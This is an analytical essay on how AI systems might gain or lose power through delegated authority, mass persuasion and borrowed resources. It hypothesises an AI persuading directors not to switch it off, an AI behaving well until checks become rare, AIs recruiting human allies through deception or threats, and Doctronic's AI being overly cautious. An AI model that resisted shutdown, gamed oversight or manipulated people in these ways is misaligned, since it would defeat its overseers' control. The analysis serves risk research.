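Utah has been unusually open about delegating formal authority to AI. A state office can waive particular rules for one company for a limited time, and it publishes the agreements. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes a one-year pilot, running until October 5, 2027, in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults.

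Oversight loosens in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards each day. After that, physicians check a sample every week. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a different schedule, in which two physicians approve each prescription at first, weekly reviews follow, and the last stage requires a monthly sample of at least 10%. To leave the first stage, an AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a case it should have refused.

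The AI has very narrow authority. It can choose only from approved creams and gels, and it must turn away children, pregnant patients and people with severe acne. Each prescription goes out under a human physician's name and licence, so the pharmacist fills it on the physician's authority. The state can end the pilot at any time. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that Utah can waive only its own rules, which leaves open whether federal law allows the prescriptions.

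Nolla says clinicians agree with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations. At 96%, they would disagree with 40 of every 1,000 prescriptions. A physician who approves each prescription in advance would see all 40, but one who checks a 10% sample would see about four, and only after the patients have the medicine. Checking a sample may still be reasonable for low-risk medicines such as acne cream.

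An older pilot, in which the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 191 drugs, provoked more opposition. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend it. The state refused in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a physician was still approving every renewal. It has since set up a working group with the board and removed two drugs from the list. It also now requires 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs, rather than 250 in total, before oversight can be loosened.

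Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports early results. Doctronic's own physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended and asked for more information about the rest. After a second physician's review, at least one of the two had approved 97%. The sample was small. Even 250 renewals without a serious mistake would be statistically consistent with a true rate of serious mistakes of about 1.2%.

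The stages also measure an AI's behavior only while physicians are checking it, which works well for finding honest mistakes. But an AI with its own aims would have good reason to prescribe perfectly until the checks became rare, although the authority to prescribe acne cream would give it very little power.

### Maven and the war in Iran

The US military's Maven Smart System has no formal authority to attack anything. Maven, made by the software company Palantir, combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. It supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article that cites Reuters.

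With Maven, 20 people in an Army corps did targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Those 20 can therefore direct as many aircraft and missiles as the 2,000 could, but far fewer people see each target before it is struck.

O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds. If ten teams had shared the decisions equally, each would have had about 14 minutes per target. The actual time per target could be much longer, because planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, said the time for human review was exceedingly small.

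Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said in March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. The dispute is over how meaningful those decisions were. On the campaign's first day, US missiles hit a school in Minab. A UN mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

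EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on interviews with people involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. They said military records still listed the school as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, Maven then recommended the site, and some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, adds that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit a school.

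Others dispute how much of this was Maven's fault. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was to blame, according to "Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery" (Outlook India, September 2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final call. By late November the Pentagon had not published its findings.

Petraeus and Bloomberg's sources could both be right. An officer can approve a target and still add nothing to the decision if he has no time to question the recommendation or knows of no reason to doubt it. A purely human staff working from the same outdated record might also have chosen the school. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such casualties often come from assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this kind of error.

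The war also shows that faster targeting doesn't guarantee victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet in November Iran was still attacking US forces and oil tankers.

### Can authority pass to AI without a seizure?

The decisions in Utah and at the Pentagon were not meant to give an AI power over people, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that many reasonable decisions like these could together leave humans without control of their own societies. This could happen even if no AI rebelled and every system followed its instructions.

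The argument starts with competition. Suppose a physician who earns $150 an hour can check 30 prescription renewals in that time, so each check costs $5. A company that checks one renewal in ten spends an average of 50 cents per renewal, so it can charge less than a rival that checks them all, or keep the difference. As AI improves, more firms face this choice for more kinds of decisions, and those that insist on human approval lose business. Armies and government departments face similar pressure from foreign rivals and tight budgets.

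Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because of elections and consumer choice, but also because they depend on people. Governments need them to pay taxes, staff offices and fight, and companies need workers, who receive about 60% of US national income. This dependence gives people influence even when they aren't consulted. Governments that rely on oil revenue already need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies and used machines as police might hardly need its citizens.

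Losses in one area can also spread to another. A company that profits from replacing its staff can spend some of that money on lobbying for looser rules, and people who have lost their wages have less money to oppose it.

The economist Tyler Cowen called this one of the smarter arguments he had seen but was far from convinced. Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* quotes and answers his reply. Cowen asks when humans were ever in control. He also doubts that AI systems would join forces against people, since American and Chinese systems are unlikely to cooperate much. He thinks lasting checks and balances are more likely.

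Mowshowitz replies that no single group ever had to be in control, because human preferences, taken together, still did most to shape what happened. He adds that the argument doesn't require AI systems to conspire. This seems right, and it answers Cowen's point about cooperation. The point about checks and balances is harder to answer. AI systems working for rival owners might restrain one another, as companies and governments do now. Mowshowitz responds that a balance of power protects only those who have some power in it, and that checks and balances among humans have not given monkeys what they want.

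Another possible reply is that people can stop at any step. Utah's agreements expire, and its physicians had a licensing board that could object in public. But the pilot continued, and such bodies would lose much of their influence in the world that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The incentives they describe are already easy to recognise, but there is much less evidence that the loss of influence would be permanent, which is what would make it a catastrophe. They suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI and how much money AI spends unsupervised, which would at least show how far the process had gone.

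### Orders that people refuse

Delegated authority works only while other people obey. The leaders of the August 1991 Soviet coup included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, so they had formal command of one of the world's largest armies. Elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

The shipping AI has a far weaker position than a defence minister. If it asks a carrier to use a different port, the carrier will probably do so, because such changes happen every week. If it asks the carrier to leave 400 containers on a disused airfield, somebody will phone the firm. The carrier will have a record of the request, and the firm may then withdraw the AI's authority. The authority is therefore most useful for actions close to the AI's ordinary job, and the figure of $600 million of goods a month overstates what the AI could do for other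 ends.

People don't always question strange orders, though. In a 1966 experiment, a stranger phoned 22 nurses on hospital wards, said he was a doctor and ordered twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. All but one set out to give it before an observer stopped them. When other researchers repeated the test in 1977 with a drug the nurses knew, and let them talk to colleagues, only 2 of 18 were ready to comply. People seem more likely to question an order when they know enough to see the problem and have someone to ask.

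In the Bangladesh theft, a bank handling one of the payments noticed that the thieves had misspelt "foundation" and asked about it, which saved $20 million.

Both conditions get harder to meet as organisations rely more on AI. An officer with a few minutes per target has no time to ask anyone. A physician who has agreed with the last 200 recommendations may read the next one less closely. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, written by a US Air Force officer, argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. They may find this difficult if the machine now does the work that used to teach them how.

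### When the recipient is also an AI

Suppose the carrier replaces its dispatchers with an AI that accepts bookings. An instruction to move 400 containers might have taken a dispatcher all morning, long enough for a colleague to ask about it. Two AI systems could arrange the booking in seconds, before anyone at either company saw it.

Two checks are also less useful if they fail in the same cases. If two dispatchers each miss a tenth of bad orders, and their mistakes are independent, only one bad order in a hundred gets past both. If the dispatchers are instead two copies of one model that miss the same orders, one in ten gets through. The US military may face this problem. After Minab, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The extra checks could catch an outdated record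 that a hurried analyst would miss, provided they use information that Maven's recommendation wasn't based on.

An AI given authority isn't always more obedient than a person. Doctronic's physicians judged that its AI had been overly cautious in 31% of the cases it referred to them for clinical reasons, so patients would sometimes have got their medicine sooner from a human. But one of the company's chief executives told Fierce Healthcare that it could tune the system to approve more. The Soviet coup leaders had no comparable way to change how their troops behaved. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to find AI officials and soldiers attractive partly because machines under reliable control would not refuse orders out of personal conviction.

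## What is it worth to talk with hundreds of millions of people?

An AI with no authority over people can still try to persuade them. The shipping firm's AI can reach a few hundred staff and carriers. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to eWEEK's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026). By the middle of the year it had close to a billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). Google reported 750 million monthly users for its Gemini app in early 2026, and Meta reported a billion monthly users for its assistant in 2025, but monthly counts include people who open the app only once a month.

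OpenAI's public data counts messages rather than minutes. ChatGPT handled 4 billion messages a day in late 2025, or about 35 a week for each weekly user. If each message takes a minute to write or read, that is roughly half an hour a week. People also use the service more as they get used to it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task.

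In 2025 OpenAI and a Harvard economist sorted ChatGPT conversations by purpose. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, 28.3% were for practical guidance (including tutoring, repairs and health), 28.1% for writing and 21.3% for looking for information. Most conversations in these categories have nothing to do with politics.

An assistant that talks with hundreds of millions of people could shift their opinions or influence what they buy and how they vote. It might also recruit unpaid helpers. It would learn private facts from its conversations, and people who rely on it may resist anyone who tries to take it away. Of these advantages, persuasion has by far the most evidence behind it.

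### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 paid participants. In the first three, each participant rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

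| Persuader | Extra agreement compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations.

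The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, largely regardless of whether the claims were true. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. An AI might therefore lose much of its lead in speech, because people can't listen to 300 words as quickly as they can read them.

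The fourth experiment used real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence.

These effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months.

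In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), seven-minute chats with AI also raised the share of UK adults who signed a real petition with their name and email address, by an average of 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Most of the increase came from people who already supported the cause. The chats that changed the most opinions were not the ones that produced the most signatures, so the debating results may be a poor guide to what people will do.

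### Covert influence

Participants in these experiments had agreed to talk about a set topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group had a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second had an unmodified chatbot, and the third had an unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

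Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The gap would probably be smaller months later, since the open conversation came at the end and its effect had less time to fade.

The covert chatbot had to wait for users to bring up economic policy, which people rarely ask an assistant about. A company can't make its users sit through a 14-minute argument about tax. If its assistant kept raising the subject, people might notice or leave. University of Michigan researchers found that people turn against chatbots that disagree with them on social issues, according to Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026).

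Covert influence works much better when people have come for a recommendation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular readers chose an ebook from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. Of those who used a search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those who used a chatbot told to promote them. When the chatbot was also told to hide its intent, 40.7% chose a sponsored book, and only about 15% noticed any bias.

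Hidden steering added 18 points for books but only 1 for economic policy. The readers wanted advice and probably had no strong feelings about which book they got. Users ask for guidance of some kind in more than a quarter of ChatGPT conversations, so an assistant's owner has many more chances to influence a purchase than a vote.

Warnings have had mixed results. A "Sponsored" label and an advance notice reduced the 61.2% only to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. In *Just the Facts* (2026), telling people that an AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect on their belief in conspiracy theories. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing the intent to persuade made the AI less persuasive on all 60 UK policy issues it covered.

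### Getting people to listen

Political campaigns have to win attention before they can persuade anyone. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that reported replies to its AI chatbot from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted. The campaign said 10 to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every million voters targeted, that is 17,000 replies and 1,700 to 3,400 long conversations. If each long conversation worked as well as the open conversation in the eight-week experiment, the campaign would change about 360 to 710 minds.

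Tadepalli also notes that Republicans bought about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet the polls underestimated Democrats. This is weaker evidence, since an advertisement is not a conversation and many other things move elections. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, agrees that the main constraint is getting people's attention. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once a campaign has paid to reach people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving would be useful to a campaign but not transformative.

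The company that runs a popular assistant already has the attention that campaigns struggle to buy. Its difficulty, as in the eight-week experiment, is that users choose what to talk about.

### A small shift or a few key people

A very small effect can still matter across a huge audience. Suppose 60 million voters use an assistant that covertly moves 1% of them from one candidate to the other. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so

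change in the lead = 2 × 60 million × 0.01 = 1.2 million votes

In an election with 100 million voters, that could reverse any result closer than 1.2 percentage points. It would not change the outcome of a landslide, and votes may be harder to change than opinions on a policy. But small effects do add up. In 2010 Facebook showed about 60 million Americans a message urging them to vote, and researchers estimated that it produced 340,000 extra votes, mostly through users' friends.

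Now suppose the nine-member board from the earlier example is about to vote 5 to 4 to switch off the AI. To prevent this, the AI needs to change the mind of one of the five directors in the majority. If each of them independently has a 1% chance of changing their vote, the AI has about a 5% chance of success. If an open conversation raises each director's chance to 21%, the AI's chance rises to 69%.

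1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 5%

1 − 0.79^5 ≈ 69%

Five good conversations could be worth more to this AI than covert influence over 60 million people. The 21% is probably much too high for a director, because she knows the subject and has to defend her vote. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage over human persuaders was smaller with better-informed people. But even with a 5% chance of persuading each director, the AI would succeed 23% of the time.

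An AI with a large audience is more likely to be talking with key people already. A government minister may already ask ChatGPT to tidy up her speeches, while the shipping firm's AI would have to find a way to reach her.

### Helpers and loyal users

Talking with so many people could also help an AI find the rare person willing to take a serious risk for it. If one user in a million would, a service with a billion users would have 1,000 such people. Nobody knows the real rate. In the experiments, people were asked for a signature, a choice of book or part of a £1 bonus, but never for a large sacrifice or anything illegal. An ethics board would be unlikely to approve an experiment that did ask for those things.

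In one of a few alarming cases, a man broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in December 2021, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot on the companion app Replika, and the chatbot had encouraged him when he described his plan. The plan was his own, so the case shows that a chatbot can encourage a willing person but doesn't show that it can recruit someone for its own project. An assistant that tried to recruit people would also leave a record of every attempt on the company's servers.

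Users who are attached to a model may defend it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that the company brought the old model back for paying customers within days. Their influence didn't last, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when it said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. With 800 million weekly users, that could still be several hundred thousand people, but OpenAI had other models to offer them.

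People's reliance on an assistant for work may protect it more than their affection does. A hospital that had reorganised its records around one assistant could not stop using it quickly, even if the staff disliked it.

### Who owns the audience?

The company that runs an assistant decides how it behaves and can change that behaviour for everyone at once. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The next month, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. One person with the right access could therefore reach the whole audience, although users noticed this clumsy attempt almost immediately.

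A company can also sell its audience. Character.AI, which lets users talk with AI characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. According to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), many of its users had treated the characters as friends, therapists or romantic partners. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company less than three weeks old, won the bidding for the platform. Character.AI revealed the investment firm behind the bidder, Octave Advisors, only after a judge made disclosure a condition of the bid.

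The price for Character.ai at its bankruptcy auction was more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The buyer gets the brand, the apps, the AI models, and users' accounts and chat histories, except those of users under 18. The sale still needs a court's approval, and a hearing is due on December 7 and 8. Before the auction, 42 state attorneys general had moved to block the sale.

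The attorneys general counted more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. By that count, the buyer is paying about $1.70 per adult American account, including the software. Lawsuits over the deaths of young users presumably lowered the price, and many accounts may be inactive. But the price is also low because users can easily leave.

If the sale goes through, people who have confided in a character for years may find that its new owner has changed what it says. Neither they nor the AI behind the character gets to decide this. A company can replace its model overnight and keep the audience, leaving the old model with none.

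### Do rival assistants cancel each other out?

If two assistants pushed in opposite directions, some of their influence would cancel. For example, if 60% of people used an assistant that moved its users 1 point towards a policy, and 40% used one that moved them 1 point away, the average shift would be 0.2 points towards the policy.

average shift = 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 points

If both pushed the same way, the average shift would be the full point. AI companies may well disagree about elections, but they share an interest in questions such as how strictly to regulate AI. Their models also learn from much of the same text, so the models could share an unintended bias.

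Rivals may not be equally persuasive either. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people and found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Hackenburg and colleagues add that companies could favor one side by choosing which positions their models will argue for, even if both sides had equal access to the best models.

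An average near zero can also hide large effects on individuals. In the example, every user still moved by a point, and a director who uses only one assistant hears only one side of the argument.

Hearing the other side does seem to help. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had AI argue for or against conspiracy theories in conversations with 3,996 Americans. The AI could strengthen or weaken their beliefs, but later corrections reversed the harm. The researchers supplied those corrections, but someone who asks an assistant which mortgage to choose has little reason to ask a second one unless they suspect a problem.

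## Does it matter whether an AI holds a resource or only has access to it?

An AI can lose almost everything else it uses as easily as it can lose its audience. Its chips, bank account, mailbox and robots belong to other people, who can revoke its access.

The law doesn't let an AI own property, so an AI could hold a resource only in a practical sense, if nobody was able or willing to take the resource away. Even for people, ownership is a matter of degree. A homeowner is harder to remove than a tenant, but a government that needs her land for a road can force her to sell.

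### A test of a secure hold

How securely an AI holds a resource depends on who can end its access, how fast they can do it, what they would lose by doing it, and whether they would notice a reason to do it.

Several parties can usually end an AI's access to a resource. For example, a shipping firm can close its AI's accounts, the developer can withdraw the model, the cloud company can cut off the servers, and the state can order any of them to do so. The AI keeps working only while all four allow it. If each had an independent 5% chance of stopping it in a given year, the AI would have an 81% chance of still working after one year and a 36% chance after five.

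The answers for each resource are rough, because deployments differ a lot.

| Resource | Who can end the access | How fast | Cost to them | Would they notice a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Developer, cloud company, customer, state | Minutes to hours | Lost work, unless another model can take over | They see how much it uses, but less easily what for |
| Money | Account holder, bank, courts | Minutes to days | Usually low | Often, because payments leave records |
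| Private data | Whoever runs the system that stores it | Minutes for new data, perhaps never for copies | Low | Rarely, because reading is part of the job |
| Machines | Operator, often the maker, anyone near a stop button | Seconds to days | Idle machines and late deliveries | Usually, because people can see them move |
| Delegated authority | Whoever granted it | Minutes to weeks, since others have to hear about it | Low at first, higher once staff forget how to do the work | Quickly for strange orders, slowly for ordinary ones |
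| Audience | Company that runs the service, state | Hours | Lost users and revenue | Quickly if the influence is clumsy |

Private data is the hardest resource to take back from an AI because copies outside the firm are so difficult to track down. But the AI needs compute to use the data or any other resource, so whoever stops the model also ends its use of the money, the mailbox and the robots.

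### The June 2026 withdrawal

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to any foreign national, including foreign members of its own staff. The law firm called this extension of export controls unprecedented.

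Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers that day because it had no reliable way to check every user, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). It told users that running Fable sessions would end with an error and new ones would open on another model, 9to5Mac reported.

The US government feared that hostile users could get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the technique for doing so had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic did not think this justified recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but it complied with the directive.

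The decision needed very little agreement. The Commerce Department did not consult other agencies through a formal review, and one of its officials told Congress that it didn't have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

Late in June the government let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW.

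One department therefore cut off a huge audience's access to a model within hours, over its developer's objections, and Anthropic and its customers bore most of the cost. But the order did not require Anthropic to delete the models. An AI in this position would have lost access to its customers' mailboxes, accounts and machines, while copies inside the company could have kept running. The government was worried about the people using the models rather than the models' own aims, so the case doesn't show how quickly officials would recognise an AI working against its principals.

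### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon had the opposite worry, that a supplier had too much control over an AI the military relied on. Anthropic's terms banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, demanded that the company allow all lawful uses. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could compromise government systems.

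Hegseth relied on two laws, and a different court reviewed the designation under each.

In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic, concluding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems, and could not see what the military asked it. Anthropic also can't patch Claude like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace the old one. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it.

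In September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had already stopped the model from doing tasks government users wanted. Anthropic had told the court that it has no remote off switch. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

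The rulings are partly compatible because the laws differ. The law in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The law in the Washington case covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade association, objects that this reading treats an openly stated contract term like a hostile act. Judge Karen Henderson made a similar argument in her dissent. The courts disagree, however, about why the government acted. Lin found that it was retaliating for criticism, while the Washington majority found that it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term.

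Neither case is settled. When Lin ruled, the government was likely to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In the other case, Anthropic asked the full Washington court on October 13 for a rehearing, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request.

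A developer can therefore be unable to switch off a copy of its model and still decide what replaces it. If an AI had its own aims, running on the Pentagon's servers would protect it from Anthropic but not from the Pentagon. That protection might also be temporary, because the next version of the model could have different aims.

### How much is borrowed power worth?

The shipping AI's 2,000 robots, purchasing limit and right to instruct carriers are all on loan, and if it turned against the firm, the people who lent them would have every reason to take them back. On this view, the resources are nearly worthless to the AI because it loses them as soon as it uses them for its own ends.

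How soon depends on detection as well as on the speed of withdrawal. If the chance of detection is the same every day, then

expected days of misuse = 1 ÷ daily chance of detection + days needed to withdraw access

With a 20% daily chance of detection and one day to withdraw access, the AI keeps access for six days on average. If the daily chance is only 1%, the average is 101 days, and withdrawing access faster would hardly shorten it. If the daily chance is 20% but withdrawal takes 180 days, the average is 185 days, almost all of it after detection.

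Six days is far too short to build a lasting position of power, but it can be long enough for one irreversible act. The thieves who robbed Bangladesh's central bank needed only brief access to its payment system. Being able to revoke access therefore protects much better against an AI trying to keep power than against one trying to do specific damage.

It also does little to restrain the shipping firm's owner if she uses the AI to do harm. The AI's developer or her government might cut her off, but they would first have to find out what she was doing. A government is harder to cut off, although the Pentagon's complaint shows that even an army can worry about its access to a private company's AI.

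### Would anyone notice, and would they agree?

Defenders of the view that AI could gain lasting power reply that an off switch is useful only if somebody knows to press it. An AI that reads the firm's mailbox to study the directors opens the same messages as one that reads it to answer carriers. Karnofsky describes a scenario on Cold Takes in which AI systems mostly behave well while they wait for a chance to act together. People see scattered incidents, but not enough to make them give up AI. He compares this to the period before a revolution, when there are warning signs but the change from peace to fighting still comes quickly.

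Waiting has disadvantages for the AI, though, because while it behaves well it is doing its principal's work, and the firm can replace it with a newer model at any time for ordinary business reasons. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents inside leading AI companies could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments but not sustain them against a determined effort to shut them down, though it predicted that more robust ones would become more plausible within months.

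Agreement looks like a weaker obstacle than detection. When any one of four parties can end the access alone, it doesn't have to persuade the others, and in June the Commerce Department didn't have to persuade even the rest of the government. Agreement would matter more if copies were running for thousands of customers in many countries. It would matter most if the developer had published the model's parameters, because anyone with enough chips could run it and nobody could recall every copy. Governments would then have to find the computers one by one, with help from other governments that might not want to give it.

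### What if people depend on the AI?

Even people who notice a problem may hesitate if they can't work without the AI. The dispute with Anthropic is an unusually good test of this because Trump's order reached many agencies on the same day. The federal government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed it within about a week. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days, and Hegseth wanted Anthropic to keep providing services for up to six months, although he had just called it a security risk. By April, according to news reports mentioned in Lin's order, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos.

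A simple rule shows how dependence changes the decision. A firm that cares only about its own losses should switch off a suspect AI when

chance that the AI is misbehaving × harm avoided > cost of switching it off

Suppose the shipping firm would lose $100 million if its AI had turned against it. If switching the AI off would cost $10 million in late deliveries, the firm should do so once it is more than 10% sure that the AI has turned. If the staff have forgotten how to run the warehouse and switching it off would cost $60 million, the firm should wait until it is more than 60% sure. The AI then stays on longer without doing anything to resist. The firm may also wait longer than is good for other people, because its calculation leaves out harm to them.

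But dependence protects AI in general more than it protects any one system. Fable's users had another model the same evening, which is partly why its withdrawal caused so little disruption. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers. A firm that can replace its AI within days will do so on slight suspicion, so being useful gives an AI little protection in a competitive market. Karnofsky's argument avoids this problem by assuming that AI systems cooperate against people. If they did, swapping one for another would not help, and the firm would have to manage without any of them. The argument depends heavily on that assumption, and rival models that reported one another would undermine it.

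### Could human allies hold property for an AI?

Karnofsky considers the objection that people could unplug the servers. He accepts that this would make things harder for AI systems but isn't very reassured, because they could recruit human allies to rent or buy property and servers for them. Everything would officially belong to people, so the authorities might struggle to see the danger. He thinks a fairly modest amount of property could house a very large population of AI systems.

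If a human ally held the resources for the AI, they would be out of the firm's reach, and out of the developer's too if the AI could run without the developer's help. But the AI would then have to answer to the ally, who could turn off the power if he owned the building, or keep the money if it was in his own account. The AI couldn't sue him, because it has no legal standing and a judge would not uphold the arrangement.

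The AI would therefore need the ally to stay loyal, and Karnofsky doesn't examine whether the ally would. He suggests that AI systems could win allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of better treatment once the AIs are in charge. Each is a poor basis for a long partnership. A deceived ally may find out the truth, and a threatened one has a reason to go to the police. A promise of future reward motivates only someone who expects the AI to win and then keep its word, and that person could do nothing if the AI broke it.

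Money may work better. If the AI earns its ally $50,000 a month, he has a good reason to keep it running and say nothing. But once he could legally rent a model that earns nearly as much, he would no longer need to risk prison by running this one.

Human conspiracies suggest that this kind of loyalty can last for years and then end in a day. In 2014 a jury convicted five former employees of the investor Bernard Madoff of helping with his long-running fraud. They had been well paid, and reporting him would have exposed their own part in it. When Madoff told his two sons about the fraud in December 2008, they reported him that day, and the FBI arrested him the next morning. Such cases may make betrayal look more common than it is, because successful conspiracies leave no court records.

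More allies could hold more property, but it would also be more likely that someone talked. If each ally had an independent 5% chance of going to the authorities in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 40% with ten allies and 92% with fifty.

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

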